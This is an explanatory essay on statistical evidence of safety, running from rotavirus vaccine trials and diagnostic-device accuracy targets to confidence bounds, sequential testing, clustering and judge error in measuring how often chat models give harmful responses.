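Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The first US vaccine against it, RotaShield, was licensed in 1998. Before approval, researchers had seen a few cases of intussusception, where one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. The review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated infants was not statistically significant and that the trials were not designed to assess this risk. The label listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and advisers recommended monitoring. Less than a year after the vaccine was introduced, officials suspended its use because of 15 reports of intussusception. Later studies found about one additional case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

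Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and needed evidence that it did not have the same problem. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), most of whom worked for Merck, describe how they designed the trial in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. They note that companies usually test a new vaccine on 5,000 to 10,000 people before approval. If a vaccine caused one additional case per 10,000 infants, a trial that vaccinated 10,000 would still have a 37% chance of showing no additional case.

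#### Design and stopping rule

Merck randomly assigned infants in 11 countries to vaccine or placebo in equal numbers. Each infant was to receive three doses, the first at 6 to 12 weeks of age, when intussusception is naturally less common and extra cases would be easier to notice. Staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose. A committee that did not know which infants had received the vaccine reviewed each suspected case. If the committee confirmed the case, a separate safety board learned the infant's group and decided whether to recommend continuing the trial.

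The board compared the numbers of cases in the two groups. If the vaccine has no effect, each new case is equally likely to come from either group, like a coin toss. If it multiplies the risk by R, the probability that a case comes from the vaccine group is

R / (1 + R).

The board could recommend stopping as soon as the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for R rose above 1. Six vaccine cases and no placebo cases would be enough, because a fair coin gives six heads in a row only 1.6% of the time. A second boundary covered the first week after each dose, when most of RotaShield's cases had occurred. It compared vaccine cases from that week with placebo cases from the full 42 days, and by the same calculation three vaccine cases with no placebo cases would cross it.

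The designers did not correct these boundaries for repeated checking. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, but the designers preferred a false alarm to missing a real danger.

To pass, the trial also had to end with the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for R at 10 or below. Merck would enrol 60,000 infants and then add groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000, until the results met this criterion. At a background rate of 50 cases per 100,000 infant-years, 60,000 infants observed for 102 days each would be expected to have about eight cases. With eight cases, the vaccine could pass if no more than four were in the vaccine group.

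A limit of 10 looks very generous, because the background risk over 102 days is about 1.4 in 10,000 and an additional 1 in 10,000 means a risk ratio of only about 1.7. The final criterion alone could not have ruled out a harm as large as RotaShield's. The trial relied heavily on the early-warning boundaries and on the knowledge that RotaShield's cases clustered soon after vaccination. In simulations that reproduced this timing, a vaccine as risky as RotaShield crossed a boundary 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which earlier study supplied the risks. A vaccine with no added risk passed 94% of the time. A new vaccine that caused the same number of cases spread evenly over six weeks would have been much harder to detect.

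#### Results before and after approval

Results from the first 60,000 infants did not meet the final criterion, so Merck enrolled another group. The board found that the results met the criterion when the database held 69,274 randomly assigned infants, according to *Robustness of the healthcare utilization results*, a later analysis of the trial. Heyse and colleagues estimate that a conventional trial with a fixed sample would have needed about 85,000. Merck kept all the earlier cases, unlike a tester who discards a failed run and starts again, and its statisticians adjusted the final estimate for the extra chances to pass.

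*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (Vesikari, Matson and colleagues, 2006) reported six cases of intussusception in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group within 42 days of any dose. The adjusted risk ratio was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 6.4. None of the six vaccine cases followed the first dose, after which the risk with RotaShield had been greatest. The FDA approved RotaTeq in 2006.

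A second manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, tested its vaccine Rotarix on a similar scale. *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (Ruiz-Palacios, Pérez-Schael and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in 11 Latin American countries and Finland in which 31,673 infants received the vaccine and 31,552 received a placebo. *A New Rotavirus Vaccine*, a summary for doctors of both manufacturers' trials, reports that neither vaccine increased the risk of intussusception.

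Years later, surveillance found a smaller risk from RotaTeq. According to the FDA's *RotaTeq (Rotavirus Vaccine) Questions and Answers*, the agency began a larger study in 2010 after research in other countries suggested a problem. Researchers used health-insurance records covering more than 1.2 million RotaTeq vaccinations, including 507,000 first doses. The label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, now gives the result as about 1 to 1.5 additional cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants within 21 days of the first dose.

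This finding does not contradict the trial, because the later estimate implies only 0.35 to 0.5 expected additional cases among the roughly 35,000 infants in Merck's vaccine group. Combining trials barely helps to detect so small a risk. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* pooled 25 trials of several rotavirus vaccines, with 200,594 participants, and found 11 cases in the vaccine groups and 9 in the placebo groups within 31 days.

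The FDA changed RotaTeq's label in 2013 and left the vaccine on the market. The same surveillance study was inconclusive about Rotarix, according to BioCentury's *RotaTeq regulatory update* (2013), so Rotarix's label did not change. Merck's trial shows why RotaTeq's added risk could be acceptable. Among infants who received at least one dose, the vaccine group had 10 hospital admissions for the main types of rotavirus and the placebo group had 187. That is about 520 fewer admissions per 100,000 infants, or several hundred fewer for each additional case of intussusception. The outcomes aren't equally serious, and the balance will differ between countries, but a fixed limit on intussusception alone could not have determined whether the added risk was acceptable.

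### Accuracy goals for a diagnostic device

Companies can agree with the regulator on minimum accuracy figures for a diagnostic device before its trial begins. IDx-DR is a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes. It gives a result without a specialist reading the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the study behind its authorisation, in which researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary-care clinics.

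The developers had to exceed 85% sensitivity (the share of people with more than mild disease whom the system flags) and 82.5% specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears). An independent reading centre judged the disease from more detailed images. The system achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so although the estimate exceeded 85%, the trial did not establish at that confidence level that the true sensitivity did. Anyone comparing a test result with a target rate needs to know whether the estimate or the confidence bound has to meet the target.

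The system missed about one in eight people with the disease. The FDA nevertheless authorised it in 2018 for use with a specified camera in adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The system can bring screening to clinics that have no eye specialist, and a false negative there has different consequences from one in a patient already under treatment.

The share of positive results that are correct also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. About 24% of the trial's participants had the disease, and at that prevalence the measured sensitivity and specificity imply that roughly three in four positive results are correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only one in three would be correct in a population where 5% have the disease.

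The choice of judge also affects measured accuracy. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of such systems, describes a Dutch study of IDx-DR in routine care. Compared with the grades of three specialists, the system's sensitivity was 91% when they used one grading standard and 68% when they used another.

### Assuming that software will fail

Device manufacturers also have to assess failures that no accuracy trial covers. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical-device risks, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Engineers often separate that probability into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then injures someone. Manufacturers must set their own criteria for acceptable risk. When they can't estimate the probability of harm, they list the possible consequences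 and use them to evaluate and control the risk.

Under IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical-device software, manufacturers assign a safety class by assuming that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. They then consider what injury could follow, taking account of safeguards outside the software. Software that could contribute to death or serious injury belongs in class C, the most demanding class, and less dangerous software belongs in class B or A.

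Suppose an error in an infusion pump's software could cause a fatal dose. The manufacturer can't put the software in a lower class by claiming that the error would occur only once in a million hours. It might be able to if it adds a separate hardware device that cuts off excessive flow and shows that the device works. As with development assurance in aviation, the class determines how rigorous the development must be and is not a prediction of the failure rate.

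Even a developer who has measured how often a chat model produces harmful responses can benefit from assuming that it will produce them and considering what happens next. A doctor may notice a wrong dose in a draft prescription, but someone at home who gets the same dose from a general chat service may take it.

### Use outside the approved conditions

A medical product's label states its intended use and the people who should not receive it. RotaTeq's label covers infants from 6 to 32 weeks of age, excludes those who have already had intussusception, and warns that no trial data exist for infants with weakened immune systems. These limits show doctors where the evidence applies, but they do not ensure that everyone stays within them. The FDA's surveillance study of the vaccine, for example, covered infants from 5 to 36 weeks old.

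Doctors in the United States may generally prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for a condition, dose or age group that the label does not cover. The FDA restricts how companies promote their products but mostly leaves these decisions to doctors. A doctor may have good evidence for an off-label use, but the trial behind the original approval may provide little evidence about its risks. Even for approved uses, side-effect rates in trials may differ from those in practice, as the FDA cautions on RotaTeq's label.

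Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval. The reporting system that revealed RotaShield's problem accepts voluntary reports from anyone, so it is good at picking up unexpected clusters. It does not record how many doses were given, so the FDA often can't calculate a reliable rate from it. Insurance records include both cases and vaccinations, and researchers can use them to compare how often cases occur soon after a dose and in a later period in the same children. These studies take much longer to organise, and the records leave out people the insurers don't cover.

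An additional risk of 1 in 10,000 ended RotaShield's use, while one of 1 to 1.5 in 100,000 led to a new warning for RotaTeq. These figures don't imply a universal limit somewhere between them, because the vaccines also differed in effectiveness. RotaShield prevented an estimated 70–90% of severe rotavirus disease and RotaTeq about 98%.

Surveillance lets a regulator approve a product before anyone can measure its rarest harms, but its first users bear some of the remaining risk. Even after Merck's trial, regulators requested further studies, and Merck and US health agencies began two, with about 44,000 and 90,000 participants.

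### Generative AI devices in late 2026

The FDA is now considering how to apply these methods to medical devices that generate text or other content. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The panel considered a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression, first available by prescription and then without one. Without a prescription, no clinician decides who should use the device, and its users are harder to predict. The committee's advice does not bind the FDA.

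In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a legal summary, describes a proposal to assess risk by how autonomously a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. The scale would run from a device that only provides information, such as a health risk score, to one that prescribes medication by itself.

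Evaluation before release would borrow from how doctors train and qualify. A company would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical conditions. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) lists possible tests, such as whether the device recognises emergencies, explains uncertainty and stays within its stated purpose. The company might also run the device alongside normal care, sampling real cases without letting its output affect patients. Such a trial couldn't show how patients would change their questions in response to the device's answers.

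Conversational devices particularly concern the FDA. A chat may begin with general information and gradually turn into treatment instructions, so the agency is considering how to assess risk over whole, realistic conversations. It also questions whether telling patients to "talk to your doctor" makes an answer less directive. Because open-ended questions and varied replies make it hard to confine a device to its intended use, the agency has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Drug regulators already make a similar trade, although a chatbot could reach many patients much faster than a new drug.

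Monitoring must also deal with changes to the device. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, lets a manufacturer seek approval for specified future changes to an AI device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and their possible risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. This works best when the manufacturer can foresee and control the changes. Many generative devices rely on another company's model, and an update to that model may alter the device in ways the manufacturer didn't plan.

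National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's discussion paper sets no current regulatory expectations, so developers can't take a target rate for harmful responses from it. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported on 3 November that the agency had received hundreds of submissions. The director of the FDA's digital health centre has said that the agency aims to issue formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

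In the meantime, the FDA is applying its existing risk-based approach to individual products. In 2026 it gave Breakthrough designation, which offers closer contact with the agency during development and review, to at least two generative systems that draft reports on chest X-rays. The designation does not authorize their sale. Both systems have a narrow task, and a radiologist reviews each draft before anyone acts on it.

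## Confidence bounds from sampled conversations and how low they can reach

The developer of a chat model can generate another million conversations overnight, whereas a drug company that wants a tighter bound on a side effect has to recruit more patients, which can take years. The developer can therefore reach much lower bounds, although the cost of judging each conversation and any correlation between failures still limit how low they can go.

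### When some conversations fail

A zero-failure test rejects a model after one harmful conversation, and a large test will often produce a few. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound that allows for them. If k of n conversations fail, the 95% upper bound U is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, adding the terms for i = 0 to k.

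Here C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i conversations from n. With no failures, only the first term remains and the equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, the zero-failure rule. With one or more failures, the equation has to be solved numerically. For low rates, U is close to 3.00/n with no failures, 4.74/n with one and 6.30/n with two. The table gives the number of conversations needed to show each target rate at 95% confidence.

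| Target rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.00 million | 4.74 million | 6.30 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.00 billion | 4.74 billion | 6.30 billion |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives matching zero-failure figures for industrial safety software, with the caveat that they hold only if testers detect every failure and raise no false alarms.

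A test that tolerates failures needs more conversations, but good models are more likely to pass it. With a target of 1 in 1,000, the model with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 would pass 37% of the time if the plan allowed no failures, 53% if it allowed one, and 65% if it allowed two. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing under any of the three plans. The bound also moves closer to the observed rate as failures accumulate. It is about three times the observed rate after two failures and 1.7 times after ten.

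### Deciding when to stop

The tester has to choose one column of the table before starting. Suppose a tester plans for 2,995 clean conversations, sees a failure, extends the test to 4,742 hoping to see no more, and after a second failure extends it again to 6,294. Under any one of these plans alone, a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. Under the three combined, it has a 9.4% chance, so the real confidence is below 91%. A tester who kept extending the test indefinitely would eventually pass such a model. Merck's rotavirus trial could grow in steps because its statisticians had planned the steps and adjusted the final estimate for them.

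Testers who want to stop whenever they like need a sequentially valid bound, which holds however often they look at the results. One simple version uses a running score that starts at 1. For a target of 1 in 1,000, each harmless conversation multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, and each harmful one divides it by 10. Each factor is the probability of that result at a harmful-output rate of 1 in 10,000, divided by its probability at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

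If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, the score doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and claim 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. This takes 3,327 conversations if there are no failures, 5,885 if there is one and 8,443 if there are two, which is 11% to 34% more than a fixed plan requires.

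#### Testing again after a fix

After a failed test, developers usually study the harmful conversation, retrain the model or adjust a filter, and try again. If they repeat this until a version passes, the result no longer has the stated confidence, just as if they had kept rerunning the test on an unchanged model. If every fix fails and the harmful-output rate stays exactly at the target, the developer has a 23% chance of getting a certificate within five attempts.

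In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) suggests treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only its failure-free running since the repair, because a bad repair could make the program worse by any amount. Daniels and Tudor (2022) distrust most software reliability statistics, but in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* they also hold that the count should restart after a failure or a change to the software.

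In 1997 Littlewood and Wright showed that keeping a failure on the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more conservative than restarting the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reproduces their figures. For one reliability claim, a program needs 4,602 demands (occasions when it has to act) if it never fails, 9,229 in total if it fails once and 13,855 if it fails twice. A tester who restarted the count after a failure on the 100th demand would finish at 4,702 with no further failures.

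Neither method corrects for repeated attempts at a confidence bound. A developer can correct for them by dividing the permitted 5% error among the attempts, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. For a target rate of 1 in 1,000, the first three attempts then require about 3,690, 4,380 and 5,070 conversations with no harmful output. The increase in sample size is small, but the developer must draw new conversations for each attempt, having already adjusted the model to the old ones.

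### Testing time for life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish the reliability that flight software needs. They calculated that if the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, engineers should expect about 10¹⁰ hours of testing before they see a single failure.

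| Copies under test | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives a very poor estimate, so a satisfactory test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli added that fault-tolerant flight systems are too expensive to test more than about ten copies.

Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's reliability from its record of failures and repairs. If these models were accurate enough, engineers could skip most testing of the final version. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these results and extended it to the required failure rate, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding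 the last one would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the estimated time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend holds at failure rates far below any the experiment measured.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testers tend to meet frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to appear and removing them improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 1,054 seconds after 130. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much total running time. In a study of large IBM systems that they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

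Developers who train away the harmful responses they find should likewise expect to remove the common ones first, so a long series of successful repairs is weak evidence about the rare ones. Retraining can also change replies unrelated to the original failure.

#### The exception for slow systems

Butler and Finelli's paper contains an exception that its title hides. They give the expected test time as

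R × K × t / P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per unit of time in real use, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted probability of failure. If a system receives few inputs in use and engineers can test each one quickly, the test becomes short. With the same limit of 10⁻⁹ for ten hours and a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. One that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every month needs 16 days.

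They didn't pursue the exception, because such systems usually aren't real-time and so fell outside their subject. They also warned that slower systems tend to take longer to process each input, and that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it.

A chat model fits the exception well from one user's point of view, because a person may start a few conversations a day while a developer can run thousands at once. At 1,000 completed conversations a second, a test of 3 million conversations takes 50 minutes and a test of 3 billion takes about 35 days.

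The exception disappears if the target applies to the whole service. Suppose a provider with 100 million conversations a day wants to show that it will average at most one harmful conversation a year. The target is then 1 in 36.5 billion, and a zero-failure test takes about 110 billion conversations, or three years of the service's traffic. However fast the computers are, the test needs about three times as many conversations as the service handles in the period in which the provider would accept one failure.

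### What three million conversations cost

Suppose an average test conversation contains 2,000 output tokens and the model's provider charges $10 per million output tokens. Each conversation then costs 2 cents, and 3 million conversations cost $60,000. Real prices vary widely between models. The same test would cost $12,000 at $2 per million tokens and $150,000 at $25.

Someone also has to judge the conversations. If a human reviewer takes two minutes over each and earns $30 an hour, judging costs a dollar per conversation, 50 times as much as generating it.

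| Target rate | Clean conversations | Generation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | $60 | $3,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | $600 | $30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | $60,000 | $3 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | $6 million | $300 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | $60 million | $3 billion |

The generation column leaves out the cost of input tokens, which include the earlier turns that the model has to process again before each reply. It also leaves out the cost of any second model that plays the user. Including these costs could multiply the total several times without changing the overall conclusion.

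A small company or a regulator could afford to test for a harmful-output rate of 10⁻⁴ with human reviewers. A large developer could afford human reviewers at 10⁻⁶ but would probably prefer an automated judge. At 10⁻⁸, an automated judge is the only realistic choice. A few companies could pay for a test at 10⁻⁹, but they would have to pay again for every new version of the model.

Judging can be the bottleneck in testing ordinary software too. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test of a control algorithm that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. Most of the running time went on the oracle, the program that checked the answers. Without it, the algorithm could handle about a million cases a second.

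In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier work and acknowledge that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible. They argue that confidence then depends more on whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and it changes with technology.

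The time and money each trial takes limit how low a bound can reach, as tests of self-driving cars show. In *Driving to safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, a fatality rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This would take a fleet of 100 cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. At the assumed token price, a developer could generate 275 million conversations for $5.5 million.

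### From a clean test to the next million conversations

A confidence bound gives an upper limit on a model's failure rate. An official deciding whether to release the model may also want to know how likely it is to get through its first day without a harmful response. This requires a Bayesian calculation. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the test results.

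Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an assessor who has no useful prior knowledge and treats every possible rate as equally likely. In terms of conversations, the probability that the next m are clean after n clean ones is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ over all rates p, divided by the average of (1 − p)ⁿ:

[1 / (n + m + 1)] ÷ [1 / (n + 1)] = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If m equals n, the result is just over one half, so after 3 million clean conversations this assessor should see only about an even chance that the next 3 million will also be clean. A service with 100 million conversations a day handles 3 million in 43 minutes, and the assessor should put its chance of a full day without a failure at about 3%.

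Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers nearly always know something about a system before they test it. But they find that modest tests add little to what the assessor already believes. In one example, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the assessor must have given it a 46% chance before the test.

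### Using other evidence without overstating it

Engineers may have good reasons to trust a system but be unable to justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only the part they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than some value. Many priors fit such a statement, so analysts report the least favourable answer that any of them gives. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, trace the idea to Bishop and colleagues in 2011. Strigini and Povyakalo later used it to predict failure-free operation.

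Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to tests with failures and applied it to self-driving cars. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, a value well below the target p. After n clean trials, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the remaining probability just above p. The confidence that the rate meets the target is then at least

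θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Prior evidence greatly reduces the testing needed only when it is already strong. Suppose the target is one in a million and the developer has evidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million. An assessor who finds that evidence 90% convincing needs about 830,000 conversations without a harmful output to reach 95% confidence. One who finds it 50% convincing needs 3.3 million, and one who finds it 10% convincing needs 5.7 million. The ordinary zero-failure test needs 3 million, but only the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this particular model.

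The saving for cars can be similar. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives an example that needs 69 million miles without a fatality instead of RAND's 275 million. Being 90% confident before testing that the fatality rate is 100 times lower than the target would produce that figure.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulations, checks of simple safety subsystems, and the record of similar systems. To use that record, an assessor would count how many systems that passed the same checks later proved free of safety faults. A chat developer could use tests of a separate output filter and the service records of earlier models.

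Such records are short, however. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, it will succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five earlier models with rates below one in 10 million would justify a θ of 6/7, or 86%, and reduce the test to about 1.3 million conversations. The developer would still have to show that those five models really had such low rates and that the new one resembles them.

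Failures during the test can quickly undo the advantage. Salako and Muhammad recalculated Littlewood and Wright's figures with a partial prior that fixes only the probabilities of three ranges of failure rates. With one choice of ranges, a program that never fails needs 46,861 demands instead of 4,602, and one that fails twice needs 75,760 instead of 13,855. With some other ranges, no number of later successes can make up for one failure, because the prior doesn't separate rates that are low enough for the claim from rates that are slightly too high.

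Assessors of real systems have often combined the evidence by judgment. Littlewood describes the software that helps shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The original requirement was that the software fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Experts considered its development, an extensive analysis of its code, and many tests that did not represent real demands. They agreed that this evidence supported a claim of 1 in 1,000, and a review of the whole plant's safety found that to be enough. Engineers also ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the number that must pass without a failure to show 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence.

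### Conversations that fail together

All the sample sizes above depend on the assumption that conversations are independent and that each has the same chance of failing. Daniels and Tudor think this assumption is unwarranted for most software. They describe a program with a counter that overflows, so it works correctly 65,535 times and fails the next time. A chat model that starts every conversation with an empty history has no such counter, which makes independence easier to defend. It is harder to defend if the service remembers earlier conversations or the model uses outside tools that change. Testers can also introduce dependence through the way they collect conversations.

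Salako and Zhao study a model in which a failure makes the next trial more likely to fail. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 fails on average, but the conversation after a failure fails 90% of the time. Failures then come in runs of about ten, with long stretches between them. The chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 consecutive conversations is 74%, compared with 5% if conversations fail independently, so a test with no failures is very weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000.

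Salako and Zhao find cases in which an assessor gains more confidence from seeing a few failures than from seeing none, because isolated failures are evidence against clustering. They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can eventually lose confidence as a run without failures continues.

Clusters in a chat test may come from users, topics or the program that simulates users. Survey statisticians estimate their effect with the design effect,

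1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of conversations in each cluster and r is the correlation between conversations in the same cluster. For rare failures, r is roughly the chance that a second conversation from a cluster fails if the first one did. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose 300,000 users contribute ten conversations each, and r is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 3 million conversations provide about as much information as 1.07 million independent ones. If none fails, the upper bound is about 2.8 in a million instead of 1 in a million. If r were 1, each user's conversations would all fail or all succeed, and the effective sample size would be 300,000.

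A test with no failures provides no estimate of r, because there are no failures to compare. The tester has to take r from earlier data or assume the worst case and count each user as one trial. If 300,000 independently chosen users have ten conversations each and none fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 1 user in 100,000 would have a harmful conversation among their ten. The rate per conversation can't be higher than this rate per user, so the bound applies to it too, whatever r is.

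Conversations from a single simulator form a much larger cluster. If one program writes the user's side of all 3 million conversations, and the tester wants the result to hold for other simulators too, the cluster size m is 3 million. Even an intracluster correlation r of 0.00001 then gives a design effect of 31 and an effective sample of fewer than 100,000. More conversations from the same simulator barely help, since the effective sample can never exceed 1/r, which is 100,000 here. The tester can either use many different simulators or limit the certificate to conversations with the simulator used in the test.

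## Errors in deciding which responses are harmful

A bound calculated from a judge's labels is a bound on the rate at which the judge flags conversations. The sample sizes given so far are enough to bound the rate of harmful conversations only if the judge makes no mistakes.

The accuracy measures for a diagnostic device also apply to a judge. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

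A judge with low sensitivity makes a model look safer than it is. If the true harmful-output rate is p and the judge's sensitivity is s, the judge flags at least sp of all conversations. A tester can therefore divide an upper bound on the flagged share by s to get an upper bound on p. If the judge catches every harmful output, three million conversations without a flag limit the harmful-output rate to 1 in a million. The limit rises to 1.25 in a million at 80% sensitivity and to 5 in a million at 20%. A run without flags provides no evidence if the judge never flags anything.

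*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a similar problem in software that takes food and drink orders by chat. In one test, the automated quality check passed all 100 conversations, but reviewers found 23 defects in them. The check responded only to missing replies and violations of fixed rules, and did not use the scores from a language-model judge.

### Eight harmful conversations among 1,000 false alarms

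Suppose a developer samples a million conversations from a model with a harmful-output rate of 10⁻⁵, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The average results are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,008 | 998,992 | 1,000,000 |

The judge labels 99.9% of the conversations correctly, but fewer than 1 in 100 of those it flags are harmful. The share it flags is about 100 times the true harmful rate, so an upper bound based on that share would be far too high to show that the model meets a target near 10⁻⁵.

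*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, shows how selective a flag must be when the event it predicts is rare. If a fraction p of conversations is harmful, then for half of the flags to be right, the judge must be (1 − p)/p times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one. This ratio is 99 when p is 1% and about 100,000 when p is 10⁻⁵. The judge in the example has a ratio of 800.

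Pinterest has the same problem when it uses a language model to measure how often people see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of views involve such posts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling mainly to avoid false alarms. For a safety certificate, it is more important to avoid missing harmful responses, because reviewers can find and remove false alarms by checking the flagged conversations, but that check cannot find harmful conversations that were never flagged.

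### Correcting the flagged rate

A tester who knows both error rates can work back from the flagged share to the true rate. If f is the false-positive rate, the flagged share q is

q = sp + f(1 − p), which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). For the judge above, it gives the correct rate, (0.001008 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), or 10⁻⁵.

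The correction is unreliable at low rates because q and f are almost equal. In a sample of a million conversations, the number of flags typically varies by about 32 in either direction, and only 8 flags come from harmful conversations. In about 40% of samples, the judge flags fewer than 1,000 conversations and the formula gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to a classifier of peer-review comments, set such results to zero, but a developer can't use that zero as an upper bound.

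A small error in the assumed false-positive rate, f, distorts the corrected rate even more. If f is really 0.11% and the tester assumes 0.1%, the corrected rate is more than 13 times too high. Telling those two values apart takes hundreds of thousands of human-labelled harmless conversations.

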